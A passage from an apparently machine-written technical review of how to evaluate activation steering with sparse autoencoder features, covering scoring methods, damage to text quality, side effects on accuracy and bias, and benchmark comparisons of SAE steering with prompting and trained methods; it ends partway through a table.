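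The proposed mechanism is that adding one direction also pushes the residual stream along every direction that overlaps with it. In the 9B model, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average direction of the selected refusal features as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features were. If the mechanism is right, much of the effect of a feature that steers at a low coefficient may come from its neighbours, so a low coefficient is not evidence that the feature itself controls refusals.

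## How are the effects and the damage of steering measured?

Steering with a feature that raises the refusal rate may also make the model repeat itself or fail at arithmetic, and measuring the refusal rate would not reveal either problem. A steering study therefore needs separate measurements of the intended behaviour, the coherence of the text and any other changes.

### Four ways to score the intended behaviour

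| Measure | What it can mistake for success | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | Words copied from the prompt or repeated in a loop | Ignore words that the prompt contains |
| Multiple-choice rate | A preference for one answer letter, or guessing | Show each question with the options in every order |
| Trained classifier | Stock phrases | Score a sample by hand |
| Language-model judge | Talk about the topic | Score separately whether the reply answers the prompt |

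Word counts are easy to compute and repeat, but the result depends on the word list. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified their top-ranked Qwen feature at c = 1000 while the model wrote recipes and explained car engines and tyre changes. Of the 45 texts, 64% contained at least one of the eight nouns that defined the philosophical behaviour. Adding "mind" to the list raised the share to 82%, and a stricter list of four nouns lowered it to 56%. The counted words can also come from the prompt. When the researchers strongly suppressed another feature, 8 of 96 answers still contained a listed noun, mostly because the model had repeated a word from a question such as "Can you feel emotions?"

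Multiple-choice rates need no word list, but steering can change which letter the model prefers. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak et al., 2024) reports that Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, answered C far more often than any other letter on MMLU when steered. If option C expressed the behaviour in most questions, the preference for C would look like a change of opinion.

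A classifier can be trained on labelled texts to recognise refusals, for example. It applies the same standard to thousands of outputs, but it may misjudge strongly steered text, which can be unlike anything in its training data. A classifier that relies on the phrase "I'm sorry, but" will also count a reply as a refusal if it apologises and then gives the dangerous instructions.

A language model can judge texts against a written description of the behaviour. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, had GPT-4o-mini score each text 0, 1 or 2 for no, partial or clear expression of a concept. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used a finer scale by averaging the grades 1 to 4, weighted by the probability the judge model gave each. A second judge from another model family rescored some of the texts, and its scores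 had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's. The scores are therefore unlikely to depend on one judge's quirks, but both judges could make the same mistake.

A judge can mistakenly reward a model that only talks about the topic. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) shows how a model completed the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" when a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" was steered. Without steering, the model offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering factor of 5, it wrote that the nurse answered politely, using "she", then commented on the use of "she" for nurses. At 12, it ignored the sentence and wrote about the shortage of men in elementary teaching. A judge asked only about awareness of gender bias might give the last reply the highest score. Yang and colleagues therefore also score whether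 a reply addresses its instruction.

Testing whether steering changes a behaviour such as honesty requires putting the model in situations where it could lie. A relevance score isn't enough, because a steered model may praise honesty and still lie as often as before.

### Dose-response curves

A result at a single strength can mislead, so many studies plot the score against the steering coefficient. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured these dose-response curves for two Qwen features, with 72 completions at each strength:

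| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 22082: texts with philosophical nouns | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Feature 22082: degenerate texts | 6.9% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Feature 2932: texts with philosophical nouns | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |
| Feature 2932: degenerate texts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.2% | 88.9% |

Most of the output for feature 2932 at 1000 was word loops or nonsense (last row), which rarely contained any of the nouns. This is a simpler explanation for the noun results than a reversal of the feature's effect.

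Ong and colleagues avoid such ranges. For each behaviour they steer, they find the widest range of coefficients without degenerate text, then generate four samples per prompt at each of five strengths. They fit a straight line for each prompt, with slope

β = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where α is the coefficient, ᾱ its mean and s the judge's score, and the sums run over the 20 samples. The average slope over all prompts, multiplied by the width of the range, is the total change in the score.

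A straight line poorly summarizes a steering effect that rises and then falls as the coefficient increases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's feature 26221 is labelled "AI self-disclaimer", for statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". At the five coefficients in the table, the share of answers with a disclaimer was 3.1%, 72.9%, 87.5%, 34.4% and 0%. A line fitted to these points falls by only 18 percentage points over the whole range, although steering removed nearly all the disclaimers at both ends. Ong and colleagues tested their curves for such bends and found only minor ones, perhaps because they had left out the strengths at which the text breaks down.

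### Many samples from few prompts

The 87.5% of unsteered answers with a disclaimer is 84 out of 96. For independent answers, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.875, n = 96 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is 79.4% to 92.7%. But the 96 answers are 12 samples for each of eight questions, and answers to the same question tend to be alike. If r is the correlation between two answers to the same question, the 96 answers carry about as much information as 96/(1 + 11r) independent ones, which is 30 for r = 0.2.

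A cluster bootstrap takes this into account by resampling whole questions, each with all 12 of its answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's interval widens to 77.1–96.9%. For the strongly suppressed feature with 8 hits in 96, the interval widens from 4.3–15.6% to 0–20.8%. Even these intervals are rough, because eight questions give little information about how much other questions would differ.

Ong and colleagues calculate one slope per prompt and test whether the mean of the 96 slopes differs from zero. More samples per prompt make each slope more precise but don't count as evidence about new prompts. Because the researchers test thousands of pairs of behaviours, they apply a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

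### Perplexity, repetition and diversity

The perplexity of a text of T tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(token t | earlier tokens))

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen score outputs by their average negative log-probability under the unsteered model, which is the natural log of perplexity. This measure detects some kinds of damage. When they suppressed three Qwen features together, the model filled recipes with invented codes, and the score rose from 0.32 to 1.41, meaning that perplexity rose from about 1.4 to 4.1.

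However, repetitive text is easy to predict, so its perplexity can be low. Amplifying the same three features at 1000 produced only degenerate text, yet its exponent was 1.33, lower than for the recipes with codes. Amplifying another feature at 500 reduced the output to a few words separated by commas, with an exponent of 0.41, compared with 0.33 for unsteered text. A study that keeps only texts with low perplexity may therefore keep repetitive text and reject readable text in an unusual style.

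Repetition detectors look for loops directly. The one Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen use flags a completion if it has fewer than 20 characters, the same word at least six times in a row, or the same character at least 21 times in a row. It misses the output with commas, because no word directly follows itself. It also misses text that repeats whole phrases.

Measuring lexical diversity can reveal repeated phrases. The simplest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The nature of thought and the nature of being" has six different words among nine, so its ratio is 0.67. Longer texts have lower ratios because common words recur, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen divide the average ratio for steered outputs by the average for unsteered outputs on the same prompts. A value of 1 means steering left the diversity unchanged.

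Diversity scores can also miss damaged text. In a control run with three unrelated features, the repetition detector flagged 54.2% of the completions even though diversity was 1.17 times the unsteered value. Very short fragments and strings of random words would score well on diversity.

### The text that passed the detector

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen rechecked every setting from which they had drawn a conclusion. They counted a completion as intact if no sequence of five words occurred twice and its type-token ratio was at least 0.60. Here are some of the results:

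| Model and feature | Coefficient | Flagged by the detector | Relative diversity | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 26221 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 92.7% |
| Qwen, 26221 | −500 | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| Qwen, 26221 | 500 | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| Qwen, 26221 | 1000 | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |
| Gemma, 3997 | −200 | 0% | 0.98 | 88.9% |
| Gemma, 3997 | −400 | 13.9% | 0.36 | 0% |
| Llama, 38565 (practical tasks) | 10 | 0% | 1.09 | 83.3% |

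At a coefficient of 500, the detector flagged none of Qwen's 96 completions, but only 12 were intact, compared with 89 without steering. Most of the rest repeated phrases such as "I ponder on the nature of". The share of answers with a disclaimer fell to 34.4% at the same coefficient, but this reduction was mostly in damaged text.

The damage also affects the suppression result for the top-ranked Qwen feature. Steering at −1000 reduced the share of introspective answers with philosophical nouns from 93.3% to 8.9%. Across all prompts in that run, diversity was 0.65 of its unsteered value and only 1.1% of completions were intact.

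The Gemma and Llama results show that steering can have a strong effect without this damage. On Gemma, a coefficient of −200 raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, and nearly all the text stayed intact.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose the thresholds for intact text by inspection and haven't compared them with human ratings. The thresholds are also too strict for text that naturally repeats phrases, such as recipes and lists of instructions. Amplifying the top-ranked Qwen feature at 500 on practical tasks left diversity at 0.92 of its unsteered value, but only 15.6% of completions counted as intact. The share of intact text therefore means little unless it is compared with the unsteered share on the same prompts.

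A judge model can also rate coherence. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering and prompting across many behaviours and reported a coherence score of 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) notes that nearly all steering evaluations use single-turn prompts. In a longer conversation, the model also reads its own earlier steered replies, so the damage could build up.

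### Anthropic's 2024 test of 29 features

Steered text can be fluent and still contain wrong answers or new opinions. In October 2024, Anthropic published a test of these off-target effects in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers picked 29 features related to social bias and politics from the SAE with 34 million features, and ran every test while steering each feature. They measured ability with MMLU and PubMedQA (questions about medical research), nine kinds of social bias with the BBQ benchmark, and opinions on abortion and immigration with multiple-choice questions.

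"Evaluating feature steering: A case study in mitigating social biases" varied the steering factor from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy stayed fairly close to its unsteered level between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside this range. The paper called this range the "sweet spot" and looked for changes in bias and opinion within it.

Raising the feature for gender bias awareness from −5 to 5 increased the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may overemphasise gender.

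The political features also had large effects. The feature labelled "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the immigration feature changed it by 3.9 points. However, the appendix describes the immigration feature more narrowly, as firing on the idea that foreigners take jobs from native workers. The immigration feature may have had little effect because most of the questions weren't about jobs.

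The appendix also compares these effects with those of prompting. When Durmus and colleagues told the model to hold generally anti-abortion views instead of generally pro-abortion ones, anti-abortion answers rose from 12.8% to 83.0%, and anti-immigration answers rose about half as much, from 16.3% to 51.5%. For the steered feature, the off-target effect was 43% of the intended one. So the model seems to connect the two opinions even without steering, and this connection may explain the feature's effect on immigration answers better than poor separation of the feature does.

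Steering with a feature for political neutrality raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of neutrality, but guessing would also give 50% if the questions had two options. The model's accuracy on MMLU makes general guessing unlikely, though it could still have guessed on opinion questions. Asking the model for written answers would distinguish neutrality from guessing.

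The most encouraging result came from a feature for multiple perspectives. Steering it at a factor of 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. Steering a similar feature for neutrality also lowered bias but reduced accuracy somewhat. Anthropic estimated all these figures from ten samples per question, so small changes may be noise. It also applied steering to the question as well as the answer, which may have changed how the model interpreted the question.

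### What a refusal feature did to arithmetic

O'Brien and colleagues found much larger losses in Phi-3 Mini. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and recorded which features were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens. They clamped candidates from this set to a value of 12 and measured the refusal rate on 250 prompts. Feature 22373 raised refusals most consistently, so they used it for the main tests, with clamp values of 10 and 12. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back, so that error can't explain the results.

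WildGuard and XSTest are sets of harmful and harmless prompts. The multi-turn attacks are conversations meant to lead the model step by step to harmful answers. TruthfulQA tests whether the model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

| Measure | Unsteered | Safety prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
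| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping to 10 raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts by 32 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 35. The gap between the two rates fell slightly, from 52 to 50 points, and clamping to 12 reduced it to 28. The steered model refused more prompts of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart, so the first row alone would overstate the success of steering. The harmless prompts in XSTest include questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

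The lower accuracy came from wrong answers rather than refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, and the model made mistakes even in subjects unrelated to safety, such as mathematics. On MMLU, these mistakes coincided with the shift towards answer C.

O'Brien and colleagues also steered with feature 216, which makes the model talk about philosophy, to test whether the problem was specific to refusal. Accuracy could fall even further than with the refusal feature, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They conclude that the losses come from feature steering in general rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. Two features are weak evidence for this, especially since both were active in the same refusal. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how much of the damage comes from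 the size of the change to the activations alone.

In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts reportedly rose from 8.0% to 60.65%. The paper also gives 60.65% for GSM8K accuracy after steering, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

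These losses are much larger than those Anthropic found within the sweet spot, but the studies differ in model, SAE, layer and strength. In both, accuracy fell as steering got stronger. The main difference may be that O'Brien and colleagues had to steer at a strength that was already reducing their model's accuracy.

### Casting a wider net

Each of these studies could find only the side effects it tested for. Yang and colleagues built a suite of 15 measurements, which adds tests of bias, jailbreaks, harder mathematics and following exact instructions to those of behaviour and fluency. For each measurement, they calculate

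ΔM(α) = M(unsteered) − M(steered at α)

with every score arranged so that higher is better. A positive ΔM therefore means damage. On two Gemma 2 models, the intended effect and the damage generally grew together as steering got stronger. When Yang and colleagues used prompts in other languages, the intended effect often survived, but the replies became less relevant and less fluent.

Some scoring methods can hide changes. Yang and colleagues ignore the sign of a bias score, so steering that turned a bias against one group into an equal bias against the other would count as no change. They also average the damage over many tests, and an average can be small even if one ability is gone, so readers also need the score for each test.

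Ong and colleagues measured how steering each behaviour affected 66 others in three models, using dense vectors rather than SAE features. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 on the four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the median excludes pairs without a significant effect.

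About 64% of the variance in these effects followed one pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Many side effects that look separate may therefore be a single change in style. Reply length explained at most 19% of the effects, so the pattern isn't just longer text.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring dozens of behaviours for every feature takes a lot of compute. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 generated texts per model. Researchers have therefore tried to predict the side effects without steering.

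Comparing steering directions is a poor way to predict their side effects. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects, and a low cosine with the refusal direction didn't mean that steering would leave refusals unchanged. The cosine between two directions is also the same in either order, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant side effects whichever behaviour was steered, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this.

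Ong and colleagues estimate how steering at one layer changes the activations a few layers later, then use a probe for each behaviour to estimate the effect on that behaviour. They learn both parts from unsteered text. The method predicted the correct sign for 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged as important.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, from June 2026, tests this idea on SAE features. The study covers 300 features in each of four models and measures two properties. A feature's stability is the consistency of its effect on the next-token logits across contexts:

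S = mean over contexts of |cos(Δℓ, mean Δℓ)|

where Δℓ is the change in the logits. Its collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that steering disturbs, relative to the size of its effect on the output:

C̃ = (mean number of later features that change by more than 0.05) / (mean ‖Δℓ‖ + ε)

with a tiny ε to avoid division by zero. The predictors all come from the unsteered model and its SAE. They include how crowded the feature's decoder direction is, how often the feature fires, which other features fire with it, and how strongly its direction affects the logits when the later layers are skipped.

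A regression on these predictors ranked unseen features by stability and by the number of disturbed features, which gave the rank correlations in the table. For stability, this test used a version of S that keeps the sign of the cosine. A second test steered with features predicted to be clean or messy on fresh text:

| Model | Correlation, stability | Correlation, disturbed features | S, clean against messy | C̃, clean against messy |
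|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.610 against 0.538 | 3.49 against 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.879 against 0.803 | 0.68 against 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.174 against 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 against 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.220 against 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 against 0.281 |

The selected features were cleaner on both measures only in GPT-2 small. In Llama, they disturbed about a quarter fewer later features relative to their effect but were no more stable. The best single predictor in GPT-2 was how crowded the decoder directions were, with more crowding predicting more disturbed features. In Llama, it was the direct effect on the logits. Screening features in a new model therefore requires steering with a few hundred of them first to fit the regression.

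The study's steering was also much weaker than in most behavioural experiments. It added the decoder direction with a coefficient of 1 at the last token only, whereas Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used coefficients of up to 400 at every token in a later layer of Gemma 2 2B. Weak steering has roughly proportional effects, which makes them easier to predict. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral spread had already weakened at a coefficient of 2. Disturbing a feature also doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour. The scores can therefore help choose features for testing, but they can't replace tests of the steered text.

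### The minimum to report

A steering study should report at least these measurements:

1. The intended behaviour at several strengths, both positive and negative, with the unsteered score and a few unselected outputs at each strength.
2. A second measure of the behaviour with different weaknesses, for example a judge alongside a word count, and a separate score for whether the replies answer the prompts.
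3. Repetition, lexical diversity and perplexity at the same strengths, compared with unsteered text on the same prompts.
4. The behaviour on prompts where it would be a mistake, such as refusals of harmless requests.
5. Accuracy on at least one test of general ability, with the share of refusals and of each answer letter, so that readers can see why accuracy fell.
6. Several behaviours that the feature's label doesn't mention, chosen before steering and reported separately.
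7. The number of prompts and of samples per prompt, with intervals that treat the prompt as the unit.
8. The unit of the coefficient, and the norm ratio and cosine between the steered and unsteered residual stream.

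## Which candidates steer well, and do they beat simpler methods?

A contrast finds features that detect a behaviour, but the feature that detects it best is often poor at producing it. Suppose a feature fires on the word "primary". Its decoder direction then tells later layers that the current word is "primary", and they use this to predict the next word, which is much more likely to be "school" than another "primary". Adding the direction to unrelated text therefore makes the model continue as if it had just read "primary". To make the model write a certain word, a researcher needs a direction that later layers turn into that word. The feature with this direction may fire on quite different tokens, such as those that usually come just before the word.

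### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues built a score for each of these two roles. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's decoder direction. Call this list ℓ. For the input score, they take 20 to 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and collect the most strongly activating token of each in a set T. The score is the share of T that is also in the list:

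S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

The output score needs a steering test on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". The model runs on this prompt once without steering and once with the feature's activation raised by ten times the highest activation that any feature has there. For each run, Arad and colleagues take the token from ℓ that ranks highest among the model's next-token predictions and compute

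P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, even a rank of 1,000 lowers P by only 0.4%, so the output score is almost the same as the rise in a single token's probability. On a neutral prompt the unsteered probability is usually tiny, so one steered run is enough to estimate that rise. Scoring takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU, or 27 hours for an SAE with 16,000 features.

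Two features from Arad and colleagues show the difference:

| | Feature 9508 ("primary") | Feature 8827 ("hair") |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 22 |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| "She saw a", moderate steering | A teacher responsible for teaching her son | A girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess |
| "She saw a", strong steering | Mostly the word "school", over and over | The word "hair", over and over |

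Arad and colleagues count the sentence about the teacher as showing no steering effect. But with weaker steering, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes, so the "primary" direction may have moved the story towards schools. Their success measure can't detect this change because it counts only tokens from ℓ, and the highest-ranked tokens in ℓ are spellings of "primary".

In a sample of 100 features per layer from two Gemma 2 models, most features scored near zero on at least one of the two measures, partly because high output scores are rare outside the late layers.

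A few features scored high on both, but these may still be poor levers. Feature 6820 in layer 18 of the 2B model has "contact" as its top logit-lens token, and steering with it produced "lenses" several times in one sentence. "Lenses" is also in ℓ, so this counts as a success, although the model seems to be completing the phrase "contact lenses". To test for this pattern, Arad and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

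PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

A feature with an input score of at least 0.1 tended to produce words that had high pointwise mutual information (PMI) with its top logit-lens token, whatever its output score.

The output score predicted success on other prompts. Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 sentence openings and counted the tokens from the list ℓ in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text over all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing random features instead made no significant difference. Choosing late layers explains only part of the gain, since the average for all late-layer features was about 0.8. However, the output score and the success count use the same list. A direction that promotes "hair" after one neutral prompt is likely to promote it after others, and neither measure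 tests whether the model can write a sensible answer about hair.

### How AxBench compares methods

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests this on two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are automatically generated labels for SAE features, taken from Neuronpedia, a public database. For methods that need training data, GPT-4o-mini generated 72 responses containing each concept, and the Gemma model generated 72 without it.

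To test steering, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions per concept and generated replies at 14 strengths. They chose the best strength on five instructions and scored the replies to the other five. They did this for each concept separately, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe the benchmark as using one strength for all features. A language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for three things: how well it includes the concept (C), how closely it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

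3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent reply that includes the concept but ignores the instruction gets 0, while its ordinary mean would be 1.33.

The benchmark also tests whether each method can detect the concept in new texts. Some of these texts are deliberately difficult because they use an ambiguous word in a different sense. The table gives averages over the four layers:

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
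|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction asks for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Training adds small changes to the model's weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training finds one direction that both detects and steers | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | A dense steering vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, labelled feature | The feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
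| SAE, best detector | The feature with the highest AUC on the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | The weights of a trained classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Replacing the labelled SAE feature with the SAE feature that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than either kind of SAE feature. Adding a probe's weights to the residual stream also shifts other concepts, as adding the encoder vector did in the bridge example.

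The training data may have made the best detectors worse at steering. In that data, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote all those without it, so a feature for GPT-4o-mini's style would separate the two groups. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on the detection test, about as high as the best SAE detectors. Style can't explain the whole result, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the difficult texts without the concept.

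Prompting scored highest by a wide margin, and did much better on the 9B model than on the 2B model. The mean difference beat the labelled SAE feature mainly in the earlier layer of each model. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the mean difference scored 0.322 and the SAE feature 0.191, but at layer 31 they scored 0.158 and 0.140.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the SAE results. The labels describe the texts that activate a feature, and the judge looks for the same description in the steered output. For the "primary" feature, the judge would look for the word "primary" in text about schools. The supervised methods don't have this problem because they learn from examples of the concept they are meant to produce. The benchmark also tests only whether a method can work a given concept into a reply. The methods could rank differently on other tasks, such as making a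 model more honest or less willing to refuse.

### What happens to the concepts that the filter removes

Arad and colleagues argued that SAEs did badly because many of the features had low output scores. They repeated the steering test on both layers of the 9B model and removed features below various thresholds:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
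| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but part of it appeared before they applied any filter. At layer 31, repeating the experiment alone raised the score by 0.247, and the strictest filter added only 0.083. At layer 20, the filter accounted for 0.253 of the total increase of 0.355.

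Some of the rise that Arad and colleagues found without a filter comes from how they averaged. Wu and colleagues compute the harmonic mean of the ratings for each reply and then average over replies, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over replies first and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose two fluent replies are rated for concept, instruction and fluency. One includes the concept but ignores the instruction, scoring 2, 0 and 2, and the other follows the instruction but leaves out the concept, scoring 0, 2 and 2. Each reply has a harmonic mean of 0, so Wu and colleagues' method gives 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first never lowers a score, so the SAE results look better next to the AxBench figures than they should. Arad and colleagues also used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

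A more basic problem with the filter is that it removes concepts from the average along with their features, because AxBench pairs each concept with one SAE feature. Suppose four concepts have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, with an average of 0.35. Dropping the first two raises the average to 0.6 without improving any reply. The prompting score of 1.075 covers all 500 concepts, including those the filter removed for the SAE.

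Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts remained after filtering, or how other methods did on them. In their sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features, and 0.1 must remove at least as many. Layer 20 is near the middle of the 9B model, where output scores are low, so the 0.546 may come from a small minority of the concepts. The drop from 0.373 to 0.338 between two thresholds also suggests the averages depend on which concepts remain.

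The filter probably removes hard concepts. A high output score means the direction strongly promotes a particular word, and concepts that correspond to one word are probably easier for every method. To check this, one could score prompting, LoRA and dense vectors on only the concepts that pass the filter, or keep all 500 concepts and look for a better feature for each one. Until someone runs one of these tests, the result shows that the output score identifies features that steer comparatively well, but not that SAEs match supervised methods. Even with the filter, the SAE scored only about half as high as prompting.

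### Labels from people instead of language models

Jørgensen and Hansen addressed the labels in May 2026. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature fires. If this share exceeds a threshold τ, the feature predicts the tag. They then scored every pair of feature and tag by

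F1ᶜ = max over τ of 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of posts with the tag that the feature selects, FP is the number without the tag that it selects, and FN is the number with the tag that it misses. π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a reference share of 0.001. The weight w makes scores for rare and common tags comparable. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so one wrongly selected post counts as much as ten missed ones. This favours features that fire often only in posts mainly about the topic.

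They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs. On Gemma 2 9B, the features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. Most of the gap between these features and prompting on the concept rating disappeared, so the labels mostly described what the features made the model write about. Prompting still had a higher overall score.

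Prompting also did better with these labels than with Neuronpedia's, perhaps because "baseball" is a simpler request than a long automatic description. This supports the suspicion that scores depend heavily on the choice of concepts. The comparison with LoRA is therefore unreliable, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts. The comparison with prompting is fairer because Jørgensen and Hansen tested both methods on the same labels and instructions.

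Removing the output-score filter from Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline made only a modest difference. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' result and with AxBench, where choosing the best detector didn't help. The results probably differ because Jørgensen and Hansen could choose the concepts as well as the features. In AxBench, the concepts are fixed in advance, and each needs a feature even if the SAE has no good one. Jørgensen and Hansen search all pairs of features and tags and keep the unusually close matches. A close match may be good evidence that the feature represents the topic, and such features can steer well without a separate causal filter. But the method doesn't help a researcher who needs to steer towards a concept outside the best 50.

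### Interpretability scores and steering scores

If features with good labels steer well, SAEs with more interpretable features should steer better. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 90 SAEs with 16,000 features each. They trained 30 on each of three models, using five SAE designs and six sparsity levels.

To measure interpretability, a language model wrote a description of a feature from 15 short passages, then predicted which of 14 others would activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. For steering, Wang and colleagues used AxBench's three ratings. They averaged both scores over 100 features per SAE and compared the two orderings with Kendall's τ. Without ties, this is

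τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its steering performance was τ = 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). The more interpretable of two SAEs therefore also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The link between interpretability and steering varied with sparsity. With about 50 features active per token, τ was 0.54. With 520, it was −0.22, although the negative value could be due to chance. The average within groups of similar sparsity was 0.17, with an interval that includes zero, so some of the overall link may arise because sparsity affects both scores. Jørgensen and Hansen found little difference in steering between SAEs with many and few active features. Both scores are averages over an SAE, so they don't show whether the more interpretable features within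 one SAE steer better.

Wang and colleagues propose choosing features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. They call the measure Δ Token Confidence:

C = −(1/k) × (sum of log p over the k most likely tokens)

ΔC = C(steered) − C(unsteered)

They used k = 1 and the prompt "From my experience,". If the probability of the most likely token rises from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is −1.39. If it falls to 0.05, ΔC is +1.39. They looked for features with a large positive or negative ΔC. Unlike the output score, ΔC does not depend on which tokens become more likely, so a direction that makes the model repeat a comma with high probability could score well.

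| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
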